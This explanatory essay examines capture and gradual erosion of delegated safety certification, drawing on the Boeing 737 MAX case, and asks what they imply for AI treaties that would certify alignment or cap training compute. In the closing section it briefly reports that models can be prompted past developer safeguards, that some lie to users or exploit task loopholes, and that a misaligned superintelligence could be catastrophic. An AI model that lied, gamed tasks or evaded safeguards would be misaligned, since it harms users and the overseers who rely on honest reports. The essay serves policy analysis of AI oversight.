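# Capture and erosion of delegated safety certification: what it means for AI treaties

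## What a safety certifier does and what an AI treaty would ask of one

A safety certifier is a body that formally determines whether a product or system meets a safety standard. Aircraft, ships and many medical devices need certification before the public may use them. Since 2023, researchers and campaigners have proposed international treaties on artificial intelligence, and under many of these a developer could build or release a powerful AI system only after a certifier had found it safe. Such a treaty works only if the certifier can refuse certification. In other industries, certifiers have sometimes approved products they should have refused, because they depended on the manufacturer or on a powerful government.

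### How certification works, and why authorities delegate it

A city might require that a passenger lift's cable hold several times the weight of a full car, and that its brakes stop the car if the cable snaps. Those requirements are the standard. The company that wants to open the lift is the applicant, and it has to show that it meets the standard with calculations, test results and a working lift. A city inspector then examines the evidence and decides whether it is good enough, and the lift can't open until the inspector approves it.

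The arrangement is valuable because the inspector is independent of the applicant. Hans Blix, when he ran the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, compared its inspections to a lift company's. If a sign showed that the building's owner had done the checking, he said, "maybe there wouldn't be the same credibility". Trager, Harack and colleagues cite the remark in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), their proposal for an international AI body.

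Few authorities keep that distance throughout. In delegated certification, a public authority lets others, often the maker's own staff, make some of its safety findings. The city might send its own inspector to look at the cable but let the lift company's senior engineer sign off on the brakes. The engineer's signature then counts as the city's, although the company still pays the engineer.

Authorities have good reasons for doing this. One is a shortage of staff. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) found that US regulators lacked the capacity to audit AI systems themselves, and noted that a bill then before Congress would have given the Federal Trade Commission 75 new posts to help fill the gap. Another reason is the maker's expertise. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) report that some argue developers can test their own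 models better than outsiders could because they know them best. They also warn that a developer has a conflict of interest when it designs a test that may count against its own product. Secrecy is a further reason, which applies to AI but not to lifts. Trager and colleagues expect that international inspectors with deep access to the leading laboratories would carry technical secrets abroad, so they would leave that work to each laboratory's home government.

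### Capture and erosion

Delegation makes capture easier because it moves the person who makes the finding closer to the applicant. A captured certifier serves the interests of those it judges, or of a government, instead of the public's.

The economic idea of capture comes from George Stigler of the University of Chicago, who argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries as a rule acquire regulation for themselves, and that it operates mainly for their benefit. His explanation was that a favourable rule is worth a great deal to a few firms, which can repay a political party in votes and campaign resources, but usually costs each member of the public too little to justify finding out about it. One of his examples was the American limits on truck weights in the early 1930s, when railways were losing freight to the roads. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck to carry 14,000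 pounds if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. As Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, although readers have identified the article with the idea ever since.

Later scholars thought his followers were too quick to find capture. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, accept that capture is real, but they reserve the word for cases in which an industry, by its own intent and action, repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Evidence that an industry had a motive or benefited from a rule is not enough for them. They also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under weak capture, the public is still better off than it would be with no regulation.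 Under strong capture, it would be better off if the whole scheme were scrapped or replaced. In safety certification, strong capture could mean that people ride in an unsafe lift they would have avoided if nobody had certified it.

Stigler worried chiefly about firms that use regulation to keep out rivals. Carpenter and Moss distinguish this from corrosive capture, in which firms get rules or enforcement loosened so that compliance costs them less. Capture of a safety certifier will usually be corrosive, because the applicant wants approval sooner and at lower cost.

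Erosion is the gradual weakening of a safeguard through many small changes, none of which has to be corrupt. Dekker gives an example in *Why we need new accident models*. The tailplane of an MD-80 airliner moves on a threaded rod, the jackscrew, which wears out its nut if it runs dry. In the mid-1960s, when the aircraft's predecessor entered service, the manufacturer advised airlines to grease the screw every 300 to 350 flight hours. The interval had reached 700 hours by 1985, 1,000 by 1987, 1,200 by 1991 and 1,600 by 1994. In 1996 it became eight months with no limit on hours, which at Alaska Airlines meant about 2,550 hours. The airline also went from checking for wear every 2,500 hours to checking about every 9,550, and the regulator agreed to the changes. In 2000 the assembly failed and Alaska Airlines flight 261 crashed into the Pacific. On Dekker's account, nobody broke a rule in extending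 the intervals, and each extension was a small step from the one before.

The engineer Jens Rasmussen had described this mechanism some years earlier, in *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997). He argued that organisations under competitive pressure migrate towards accidents through the ordinary decisions of many people, each trying to save money or effort in one area without being able to see the whole. Dekker adds that a longer interval saves money immediately and in a way managers can measure, while the reduction in safety stays invisible until something breaks. The sociologist Diane Vaughan found a similar pattern behind the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and called it the "normalization of deviance". According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, NASA came to accept a known problem with the shuttle's seals because the shuttle kept returning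 safely.

Capture and erosion can be hard to tell apart from outside, since both end in a weaker check that suits the maker. They differ in whether anyone pushed for the weaker check. Each longer greasing interval saved airlines money, but Dekker describes committees working with incomplete information, not a campaign to bend the regulator, and Carpenter and Moss exclude drift and honest mistakes from their definition of capture. The remedies also differ. A secure salary helps an inspector stand up to a firm, but it does little for one who compares this year's practice with last year's and sees only a small change. That inspector needs to compare current practice with the original standard.

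### Four routes to capture

Money is the most obvious way to capture a certifier. A bribe can do this, but so can a lawful fee when the applicant chooses and pays the inspector. Raji and colleagues, who surveyed audits in fields from finance to nursing homes, list being selected, paid or employed by the audited firm as known ways for auditors to lose their independence. The money may also go to those with power over the certifier, as in Stigler's account, where industries dealt with political parties.

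De Chiara and Schwarz's *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* uses a mathematical model to show why a firm may prefer promising officials lucrative future jobs to bribing them. A bribe has to stay secret, but a job is public, so officials still in post can see that the firm rewards those who help it. The firm and the official never need to make a deal, so the usual anti-corruption measures have little to detect. An applicant for certification has even more direct influence when its own employee makes findings about its product, because it already controls that employee's pay and promotion.

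A certifier may also depend on the maker for information, and can then reach the maker's conclusion in good faith. Raji and colleagues report that the US Food and Drug Administration has largely deferred to companies' own benchmarks for medical devices that use AI, and that these were run on limited historical data. Long contact with an industry can also change how officials think. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer about to become US attorney general, advised a railway president against trying to abolish the new federal railway commission, because the older it got, the more it would share the railways' views. Carpenter and Moss, who quote his letter, caution that it is evidence of what Olney expected and does not show that the commission did so.

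Finally, a government can order its certifier to reach a particular finding, or warn it of the consequences of refusing. *Regulatory Capture* (Dal Bó, 2006), a review of the research, treats coercive pressure as a separate mechanism from jobs and the supply of information. Carpenter and Moss describe regulators who would like to serve the public but fear political or legal retaliation. In most of this literature, the threat comes from a firm. Under a treaty, it could come from a state that funds the certifier, so a definition of capture that mentions only industry would be too narrow here.

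### What an alignment certificate would have to establish

An AI system is aligned if its goals and behaviour are those that its developers and the public intend. Developers cannot assume that a new system is aligned, because they do not write its behaviour line by line but train it on very large amounts of data and then have to find out what it has learned. An alignment certificate would be a finding under a treaty that a system is aligned well enough for its developer to build, use or release it.

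This finding would be much harder to make than one about a lift, where an inspector can hang a weight on a cable. Much of the testing that Scholefield and colleagues describe is for dangerous abilities, such as skill at cyber attacks or deception, whereas alignment concerns how a system will behave across situations that nobody can list in advance. Even the existing tests are unreliable, since rewording a prompt can change the result considerably. The UK's AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, stated in 2024 that such evaluations could not yet certify a system as safe. Some proposals would require developers to supply positive evidence of safety, ideally by explaining how a system reaches its conclusions, but the proponents conceded that nobody could yet do this in practice.

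A loose standard makes a certifier easier to capture by any route. An inspector can pass a questionable AI system just by giving it the benefit of the doubt, whereas passing a weak cable requires falsifying a number. Raji and colleagues treat the certification of companies' environmental and social conduct as a warning, because its standards are so broad that an auditor can approve a firm's practices without improving them.

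### The chain of delegation

A treaty would also put more people between those who promise safety and those who examine the system. Such layers are common. For example, more than forty organisations certify wood to the standards of the Forest Stewardship Council, and a separate body checks the certifiers. For AI, Trager and colleagues propose that member states set up an international body to certify states rather than companies. This body judges whether each state has adopted the common rules and can enforce them. A national authority licenses the developers in its territory. Either the developer or an evaluator does the testing. An evaluator is an outside organisation that tests an AI system or audits its developer, and it relies on the developer's staff for access, data and explanations.

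| Link in the chain | Pressure from above | Pressure from below |
|---|---|---|
| Member states and the international body | States control its budget, choose its leaders and can threaten to leave | The body can declare a state's oversight inadequate |
| International body and national authority | The body can withdraw certification, and with it access to markets | The authority can withhold information, or its government can dispute the verdict |
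| National authority and evaluator | The authority can strip the evaluator of its accreditation, or pass on a government's order to approve | The evaluator can report a danger publicly, if its contract allows |
| Evaluator and developer's staff | The evaluator can refuse a favourable report | The developer can restrict access, stop paying or hire someone else |
| Developer's managers and their own staff | Managers control pay, promotion and permission to publish | Staff can refuse to sign, resign or alert the authority |

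The international body at the top of the chain would have to judge the states that govern it, a problem that a lift inspector never faces. Trager and colleagues suggest reserving seats on its board for the countries with the most advanced AI industries, as the IAEA does for nuclear technology, because those countries might otherwise stay out. The states that most need checking would then have the most influence over the body that checks them. The body's main sanction, exclusion from trade in AI products and chips, is also weakest against these states, because the agreement could unravel if a few large markets left. If a leading state holds technical secrets, the body may also have to consider that state's recommended standard without knowing the reasons for it.

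At the lowest level, the pressure falls more on individuals. Raji and colleagues report that Google dismissed researchers on its internal AI team and blocked them from publishing criticism of large language models, which later proved central to the company's plans. An outside evaluator is freer than an employee but still needs the developer's permission to see more than an ordinary user can. A signed report carries whatever goes wrong at this level up to the national authority and the international body, and they may never examine the system themselves.

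### The alternative of a cap, and the question for treaty drafters

A capability cap, a treaty limit on how powerful AI may become, avoids much of this judgement. Drafters usually set it through a measurable stand-in such as computing power, counted as the number of arithmetic operations used to train a system. One proposal in Scholefield and colleagues' review would forbid training above 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, while others use a lower figure only as the point at which certification begins. An inspector can count operations without judging a system's goals. But a cap still needs inspectors, and someone has to revise the figure as better methods produce more capable systems with the same computing power. A cap would also block safe systems that exceed it.

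If certifiers yield to pressure, the drafters of a treaty could respond in three ways. They could avoid alignment certificates and cap capability instead. They could keep the certificate and strengthen the certifier by changing who pays it, what it may see and who can dismiss its staff. Or they could assume that any single certifier may yield, and have states check one another's findings. The choice depends a good deal on how certifiers come to yield in practice. The best-known case is the Boeing 737 MAX, much of which Boeing employees approved on the US regulator's behalf.

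## How Boeing came to approve most of the 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX is a single-aisle airliner that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, certified in March 2017. One crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board the two planes. Both times, a faulty sensor triggered flight software that repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. Boeing's own employees had approved most of the design on the FAA's behalf, including the plans that covered this software.

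The most detailed account is the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote it after an 18-month investigation and blamed both bad engineering at Boeing and "regulatory capture" at the FAA. The committee's senior Republicans objected that the staff had started from the conclusion that the system was broken and "worked backwards from there", according to Roll Call's *House committee*. The staff's conclusions therefore need checking against those of less partisan investigators, but much of the report's evidence is Boeing's own emails, slides and test records, which are harder to dispute.

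### Certification by Boeing's own staff

The FAA has long relied on engineers employed by manufacturers. These engineers used to report safety problems directly to the agency as they arose. In 2005 the FAA created Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), a programme that authorizes a whole company to do certification work. The company chooses its own authorized representatives, the employees who make safety findings for the FAA. Boeing gained wider authority to approve safety assessments after a further change in 2009, according to AirInsight's *Another Issue for MAX?* (2019).

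PASS, NATCA and AFSCME, three unions that represent the FAA's certification staff, described the effect on the representatives in their *Aircraft Certification “Transformation” Pre-Decisional Involvement Report* (2017). A representative's pay and promotion depended on the company's managers, and the company's ODA office, not the representative, made the certification decision. The programme discouraged representatives from contacting FAA engineers directly. In several meetings with the FAA and ODA managers, representatives refused to answer questions about compliance, which the unions attributed to fear of retaliation.

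The unions had an interest in the matter, because FAA managers were planning to move engineers away from certification. But the Transportation Department's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General (OIG), reached a similar conclusion in February 2021. Its report, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, found that Boeing's programme did not ensure that its personnel were adequately independent, and that engineers in the FAA office supervising Boeing struggled to combine certification work with oversight. The unions had complained four years earlier that this office focused on Boeing's certification needs and put little effort into supervision.

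### A new aircraft on a 1967 certificate

In December 2010 Boeing's European rival, Airbus, launched the A320neo, a version of its single-aisle airliner with new engines that promised up to 15% better fuel efficiency. Boeing had been considering a new aircraft to replace the 737, and in January 2011 the head of its airliner business told employees he didn't expect the company to put new engines on the 737. That spring American Airlines, which had bought only Boeing aircraft for more than a decade, warned Boeing that it was about to order hundreds from Airbus. By the end of August Boeing had announced a 737 with new engines. One analyst estimated that this would cost about $3 billion, compared with about $10 billion for a new design.

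Boeing also wanted to spare its customers the cost of retraining. Pilots of the previous model, the 737 NG, could switch to the MAX after a short computer course if the FAA didn't require simulator sessions. In December 2011 Boeing promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required them. By January 2017 Southwest had 200 MAX aircraft on firm order and options on 191 more, so a simulator requirement could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million. The MAX's former chief project engineer told House staff that avoiding simulator training was a "design objective".

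Every aircraft design needs a type certificate, but a manufacturer that modifies an approved design can ask the regulator to amend the existing certificate. In January 2012, Boeing asked the FAA to amend the 737's certificate, which was first issued in 1967. The MAX was the twelfth derivative of the original 737. Boeing listed 201 significant changes from the 737 NG, of which 94 concerned the aircraft's systems. The FAA decided in July 2012 that the MAX had to meet current regulations, but its rules let Boeing ask to keep an older standard where the changes didn't affect the area in question, where the newer rule would add little to safety, or where meeting it would be impractical.

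One of these exceptions concerned the cockpit's warnings. Since 1982 most newly certified airliners have had a system that displays faults and helps pilots decide which to deal with first. The 737 had no such system, and in June 2012 a Boeing employee prepared slides on how to avoid installing one in the MAX. The employee acknowledged that the existing alerts would not comply with the latest rule, and recommended arguing that compliance was impractical and asking the finance department "how to structure our cost story". The employee also listed Boeing's authorized representatives among those whose "buy-in" the company needed, although the representatives were supposed to judge such questions for the FAA. The FAA granted the exception. Some experts told the Seattle Times that the system might have reduced the pilots' confusion in the two crashes.

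An applicant may lawfully ask for an exception and argue for it. The larger weakness was in how the rule treated changes. In 2019 the FAA convened the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities. The panel concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the rule, which worked well enough for separate changes but didn't require anyone to analyse how all the changes interacted across the whole aircraft. As with the greasing intervals at Alaska Airlines, a manufacturer could justify each change over half a century of derivatives without anyone having to examine the cumulative change.

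### How MCAS worked

The 737 sits low on the ground, and the MAX's new engines were larger than the old ones, so Boeing mounted them further forward and higher on the wing. This made the nose more likely to rise in some conditions. If the nose rises too far, air no longer flows smoothly over the wings, they lose lift, and the aircraft stalls. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was software meant to counter the nose's tendency to rise.

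MCAS depended on the angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. A small vane on the side of the fuselage measures it. When the reading was too high, the flight computer moved the horizontal stabilizer, an adjustable surface at the tail, to bring the nose down without any command from the pilot. If the reading stayed high, it could do so again. The MAX had one of these sensors on each side, but MCAS used only one and did not compare its reading with the other's. A single broken sensor could therefore make the computer treat a normal climb as an approaching stall.

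In March 2016, late in the programme, two senior Boeing managers approved a redesign that increased MCAS's authority to move the stabilizer at low speed, because the aircraft needed better stall behaviour to win certification. Boeing didn't repeat its analysis of what would happen if one or more components failed. Within hours of the approval, the company asked the FAA for permission to delete MCAS from the pilots' operating manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. House staff could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request. The chief project engineer, one of the two managers, told them he had not known that MCAS relied on one sensor or could activate repeatedly.

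Boeing had decided years earlier how to describe the software to regulators. Minutes of a June 2013 meeting record a concern that if employees emphasised MCAS as a new function, "there may be a greater certification and training impact". They decided to present it as an addition to the Speed Trim system, which the 737 already had, and an authorized representative agreed. Neither Boeing nor the FAA classified MCAS as safety-critical, which would have brought closer scrutiny.

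### The growth of delegation

The FAA at first kept most of the MAX's certification tasks. In 2013 it had delegated 28 of 87 to Boeing, or about a third, but by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91, or 87%. Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight* gives the same percentage from the OIG's audit, and notes that the delegated work included the flight-control and stabilizer plans that covered MCAS.

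Writers on the case often quote higher percentages, which measure other things.

| Share delegated | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 32% (28 of 87) | Certification tasks for the MAX in 2013 |
| 87% (79 of 91) | Certification tasks for the MAX in November 2016 |
| Over 95% | Compliance findings for the Boeing 787, an earlier airliner |
| Over 99% | Compliance findings that the FAA was delegating by early 2017 |
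| 94% | Certification activities that four US manufacturers approved for their own aircraft in 2018 |

The figures for compliance findings come from PASS, NATCA and AFSCME, who took the 99% from the FAA's scorecard. A finding is a judgement that part of a design meets a rule, so a share of findings may differ from a share of tasks. The 94% covers four companies in a year that came after the FAA certified the MAX, so it can't be the proportion of the MAX, or of its parts, that Boeing approved, though people sometimes cite it that way.

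FAA managers justified further delegation by pointing to their workload. FAA's *Aircraft Certification Management Team ACMT Gallery Walk Station Materials* (2023) includes consultants' slides from several years earlier, which use Boeing's internal data to project that its submissions would grow by 15% a year and exceed the capacity of the office that handled them. The unions had already objected to similar forecasts. They said that the number of certification projects had been flat up to 2015, and that McKinsey's consultants, when challenged, admitted to having used the industry's marketing projections. If the unions were right, the FAA relied on the companies it regulated to forecast its own workload.

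Industry had also complained that FAA engineers held up the "critical path" of certification, the sequence of steps that determines when an aircraft is ready. In 2012 Congress ordered a review, and the resulting committee recommended wider delegation. Its co-chair, Ali Bahrami, ran the FAA office responsible for large airliners. According to the unions, he left in 2013 to become a vice-president of the Aerospace Industries Association, a trade body, where he continued to argue for delegation. By 2019 he was back at the FAA as head of aviation safety. De Chiara and Schwarz's model of revolving doors would predict such a career in a captured agency, but an official who sincerely believed in delegation might have followed the same path. Neither the unions nor House staff presented evidence that he exchanged a favour for a job.

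The growth of delegation looks more like erosion than capture. Each handover was lawful, had a plausible reason and moved only a little more of the work. In *After the Max*, the aviation lawyer Almond argues that the real defect was weak supervision of the work the FAA had delegated, which he thinks fell short of US obligations under international law.

### What the representatives knew

Boeing's engineers had the expertise that is meant to justify delegation, and they noticed the fault that later caused the crashes. In 2015 an authorized representative asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. After a test flight in June 2016, a representative raised concerns about faulty sensor data and whether pilots could cope with repeated activation. Colleagues, particularly Boeing's test pilots, discounted these concerns. Another engineer asked whether repeated activation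 was a safety issue, and a colleague replied that it wasn't, except that a pilot might fight the system and end up with the aircraft badly out of trim. House staff found that the concerns raised in 2016 never reached the FAA.

An internal Boeing survey suggests why representatives might have kept quiet. Boeing reported the results in November 2016, when certification of the MAX was at its busiest, and a whistleblower later gave them to the committee. Of the authorized representatives who replied, 39% perceived "undue pressure" and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The percentages are rough, because people who had felt pressure may have been more likely to reply, or more afraid to. But Boeing collected the answers before either crash, so respondents were not trying to explain a disaster.

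House staff documented four instances in which representatives on the MAX failed to act in the FAA's interest, though they accepted that not all four broke the FAA's rules. One concerned a cockpit alert that should have warned pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. In August 2017 Boeing complained to its supplier that the alert worked only on aircraft with an optional display, which meant it didn't work on more than 80% of the fleet. A representative agreed to postpone the repair until 2020, and Boeing told neither the FAA nor the airlines until after the first crash. The FAA hadn't required the alert for safety, but once Boeing had included it in the approved design, every MAX had to have a working one. Boeing publicly blamed its supplier, but according to House staff, Boeing had tested the software itself in 2015 and missed the problem.

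### The ten-second test

A separate failure concerned test data. In November 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a flight simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated without cause, and called the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes that a pilot will respond within four seconds. The result bore directly on Boeing's safety case for MCAS, which relied on pilots to bring a malfunction under control.

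Boeing recorded the result in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. At least four authorized representatives knew of it, and House staff found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. Boeing replied that it had no record of sharing the documents and no duty to do so. House staff agreed that no rule required disclosure but argued that one should. The test involved one pilot, once, so it didn't prove that airline crews would be as slow. But an independent certifier who saw the result would have had reason to ask for more tests before accepting the four-second assumption.

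After the crashes, the National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigator, also criticised the assumption, pointing out that several alarms sounding at once add to a pilot's workload and make it harder to choose the right procedure. It was concerned that certification still didn't require up-to-date methods for testing how pilots cope with failures.

### Managers who overruled their engineers

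FAA engineers sometimes did know about a problem, but their own managers sided with Boeing. On the MAX, engineers wanted more protection for the rudder cable, which fragments of a bursting engine could cut, but managers accepted Boeing's design. AirInsight, summarising a New York Times investigation, reported that the design did not meet the FAA's guidelines for protecting flight controls. FAA managers also overruled technical experts on a lightning-protection feature of the 787.

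These disputes are closer to capture in the ordinary sense than anything in the history of MCAS, because the officials had the facts and decided in the company's favour. Managers can have good reasons to overrule engineers, who can be too cautious. But many FAA staff saw the pattern as typical, which makes it more suspicious. The MITRE Corporation, a non-profit research organisation, surveyed employees of the FAA's Aviation Safety Organization for a draft report of February 2020. Of those who responded, 49% believed that the agency would not address safety concerns, 43% believed that it delegated too much, and 34% gave fear of retribution as one reason why employees didn't report safety issues. Many also thought their leaders were too concerned with industry's business goals. These employees answered after the two crashes and a year of bad publicity, so their survey is weaker evidence about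 2016 than Boeing's own survey.

The unions gave examples of FAA engineers catching design errors when managers let them examine a design and backed their objections. On the 787, Boeing had moved the fuel-pump inlets up and towards the back of the centre tank to save weight. FAA engineers pointed out that water in the fuel would collect at the tank's low point and run back to the pumps when the nose lifted at take-off, which could stop both engines. Boeing redesigned the inlets. The unions feared that audits would rarely catch such errors, because they would check only a sample of findings, months or years later.

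### Warnings before the MAX was certified

Delegation had already failed on the 787. In January 2013 fires in its lithium-ion batteries led to a worldwide grounding, the first of a US-built airliner since 1979. At an early meeting an FAA specialist had told Boeing that the battery needed a fireproof enclosure that vented outside the aircraft. Boeing disagreed, citing weight, cost and schedule. The FAA's engineers then wrote special conditions that barred smoke and electrolyte from the pressurised part of the aircraft, expecting that Boeing would need an enclosure to meet them. But the FAA let Boeing decide whether the design met the conditions, and the company's representative wrongly assumed that the battery could not vent and so needed no enclosure.

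This account comes from the unions PASS, NATCA and AFSCME. The National Transportation Safety Board supported its main point in 2014, when it found that FAA oversight had been inadequate and that both the agency and Boeing's representatives had missed critical deficiencies. Strictly worded requirements had not been enough, because a Boeing employee decided whether the design met them. By 2014 the MAX was well into development, and the FAA went on to delegate more of its certification.

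The unions repeated the warning on 6 February 2017, about a month before the FAA certified the MAX. FAA managers planned to cut direct involvement from about 40% of the certification service's resources to 15%, and to rely more on audits after certification. The unions called this "fundamentally flawed" and cited the MAX's rudder system as one example of self-regulation failing, but they didn't mention MCAS. Their managers replied that the FAA would still focus its resources on the greatest risks. That principle was reasonable, but the FAA could apply it to MCAS only if it knew that MCAS was risky.

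### Two crashes and the grounding

On 28 October 2018 a mechanic in Denpasar, Indonesia, fitted a refurbished angle-of-attack sensor to a Lion Air 737 MAX. On the next flight, the sensor's false readings set off MCAS. An extra pilot travelling in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew to use two switches that cut electrical power to the stabilizer. They landed safely in Jakarta. The captain logged several warnings but didn't mention the switches, so the next crew didn't know how the previous one had regained control. The following morning the aircraft took off as flight 610. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots tried to raise it. The aircraft hit the sea 13 minutes after takeoff, killing all 189 people on board.

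In an emergency directive about a week later, the FAA reminded pilots of an existing procedure and warned of "significant altitude loss, and possible impact with terrain" (quoted in House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee, 2019). The FAA had deleted a reference to MCAS from the draft. Boeing described MCAS to its customers on 10 November, after airlines had asked about it.

In December 2018 FAA analysts estimated that, without a fix, the MAX fleet could suffer 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, killing more than 2,900 people. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing prepared new software. Since the estimate covered the whole life of the fleet, officials may have judged that waiting a few months carried little risk. They said publicly that they lacked the data to justify a grounding.

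On 10 March 2019 a sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 began giving false readings just after take-off from Addis Ababa. MCAS activated four times, and the aircraft crashed six minutes into the flight, killing all 157 people on board. China, Britain and other countries grounded the MAX before the FAA did on 13 March.

Some commentators blamed the airlines, but the airlines' failings don't excuse the certification. A certifier has to assume that some airlines will repair a sensor badly, and both captains had more than 5,000 hours on 737s. Lion Air did have a poor safety record, and investigators rejected photographs that a mechanic had offered as proof of the sensor repair, because they showed a different aircraft. The captain of flight 302 had reportedly not trained on his airline's MAX simulator. These facts may help explain why the crews didn't recover, and the extra pilot on the earlier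 flight showed that recovery was possible.

### How much was capture and how much was ignorance?

The OIG's findings suggest first that the FAA did not stop MCAS because it did not know the software was dangerous. Department of Transportation OIG (2020) set out a timeline without recommendations. The OIG's 2021 audit concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that the result was a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS. The FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of the software until after the first crash.

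Boeing and the FAA share the blame for that ignorance. AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020) reports the OIG's finding that Boeing failed to submit certification documents on the changes to MCAS, including its greater power to lower the nose. According to Courthouse News, the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the changes, but the engineers responsible for certifying the aircraft did not. That looks like an ordinary failure of communication within a large agency, which could have happened without any company arranging it.

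Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture requires intent by the industry. The 2013 minutes on how to describe MCAS show such intent, since they give avoiding extra certification work as a reason. The disputes over the rudder cable and the lightning protection suggest that Boeing could also prevail when FAA engineers understood a problem. These disputes are the clearest evidence of capture, but neither feature caused the crashes. The engineers who might have objected to MCAS didn't know enough about it to start a dispute.

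Ignorance can't explain everything, because the FAA studied MCAS between the two crashes. Its Boeing office began the agency's first detailed analysis of the system in January 2019. In a draft report dated 8 February, the office concluded that Boeing had complied with the regulations and that nothing required corrective action, although it questioned some assumptions. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed a month later, and the FAA never finished the report. Capture might account for the finding, but so might rules that permitted the design. House staff took the aircraft's compliance as proof that the system was broken, since the aircraft had crashed twice. Republicans on the committee were milder. In AJOT's *Ranking Members Graves, Graves Statement on the DOT Inspector General's Boeing 737*, they stressed that the FAA had followed its process and that the assumptions behind its decisions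 needed another look.

Criticism of the FAA came from both parties. Roger Wicker, the Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, ordered an investigation, and its staff reported that senior FAA leaders may have obstructed the OIG's review. The FAA accepted all 14 of the OIG's recommendations and said it had already made substantial progress on reform (Shepardson 2021, *US audit report cites weaknesses in FAA certification of Boeing 737 MAX*). Boeing acknowledged "mistakes" and said it had learned hard lessons, but the former general manager of the MAX programme told House investigators that he would still call its development a success.

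Capture and erosion seem to have undermined the review of MCAS mainly by keeping the FAA ignorant. Boeing had a financial reason to play down the software, and the FAA had given up most of the work through which its engineers might have discovered the problem. Even if inspectors had been protected from pressure, the FAA would still have needed the ten-second test result, which no rule obliged Boeing to hand over. An AI developer would be in a similar position if a treaty let it choose which test results to show its certifier. The certifier would be less likely than the FAA to notice that results were missing, because it could not compare the system with half a century of earlier models.

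## The case for capping capability instead of certifying alignment

The FAA approved the 737 MAX partly because it didn't know what Boeing's own tests had found. An AI treaty could give its certifier better information and more protection from pressure, but supporters of a capability cap doubt that this would be enough. They would ban systems above a certain capability level, even if they are believed to be aligned, so that no certifier has to judge whether the most powerful systems are aligned.

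### A draft treaty built on a cap

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed proposal of this kind, a draft treaty with commentary written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US research organisation. Scher and colleagues want to postpone artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, perhaps for decades, because they think a misaligned one could cause human extinction. They considered government licensing of AI development but rejected it on the grounds that nobody knows how to align advanced AI, "including regulators or an international standards body". On this view, capture is only part of the problem, since even an honest and well-funded certifier could not determine whether an AI is aligned.

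The draft bans training a system with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer must submit its code and data and obtain written approval before training starts. Below 10²², it needs no permission. A separate limit of 10²³ applies to further training of existing models. The 10²⁴ limit is slightly below what developers used for models near the state of the art in August 2025, such as China's DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴.

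Inspectors would check compliance by monitoring chips. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s need about a week to perform 10²² operations, so a developer using an unmonitored cluster would need about two years to reach 10²⁴.

### The argument against certificates

Scher and colleagues give most of the materials for a general argument against alignment certificates, and the history of the 737 MAX supplies the rest. It runs as follows:

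1. An alignment certificate rests on expert judgement, because no agreed measurement shows that a system is aligned.
2. The experts depend on the developer for access, data and explanations.
3. The pressure on them grows with the value of a pass.
4. A certifier may get no warning that it has passed a misaligned system.
5. A wrong pass may be irreversible.

Therefore, a treaty should rely on limits that leave little to judge.

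Certifying alignment requires judgement because of how developers make AI systems. Training adjusts hundreds of billions or even trillions of numerical weights, and nobody can read a system's goals from them or say with certainty how it will act in situations unlike its training. Scher and colleagues point out that developers have not solved much easier problems. Users can still word requests so that a model produces what its developer tried to prevent, and some models lie to users or exploit loopholes in the tasks they are given.

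Passing an alignment certification could also be worth far more than passing any in aviation. For Boeing, up to $400 million depended on whether the FAA would require simulator training for Southwest's pilots. According to Scher and colleagues, whoever controls an aligned superintelligence may gain "unrivalled economic, military, or technological power". A government that expected to gain such power would have as strong a motive as any company to press the certifier for a pass.

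The argument about irreversibility sets a very high standard for the certifier. Scher and colleagues note that the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty probably kept the number of nuclear states down, yet India, Pakistan and Israel acquired weapons without signing it and North Korea did so after leaving. The world has survived those failures, but Scher and colleagues think it might not survive a single misaligned superintelligence. Even a careful certifier would then be a worry, because small error rates add up. If it wrongly passed 1% of dangerous systems and examined fifty of them, the chance that it passed at least one would be about 40%.

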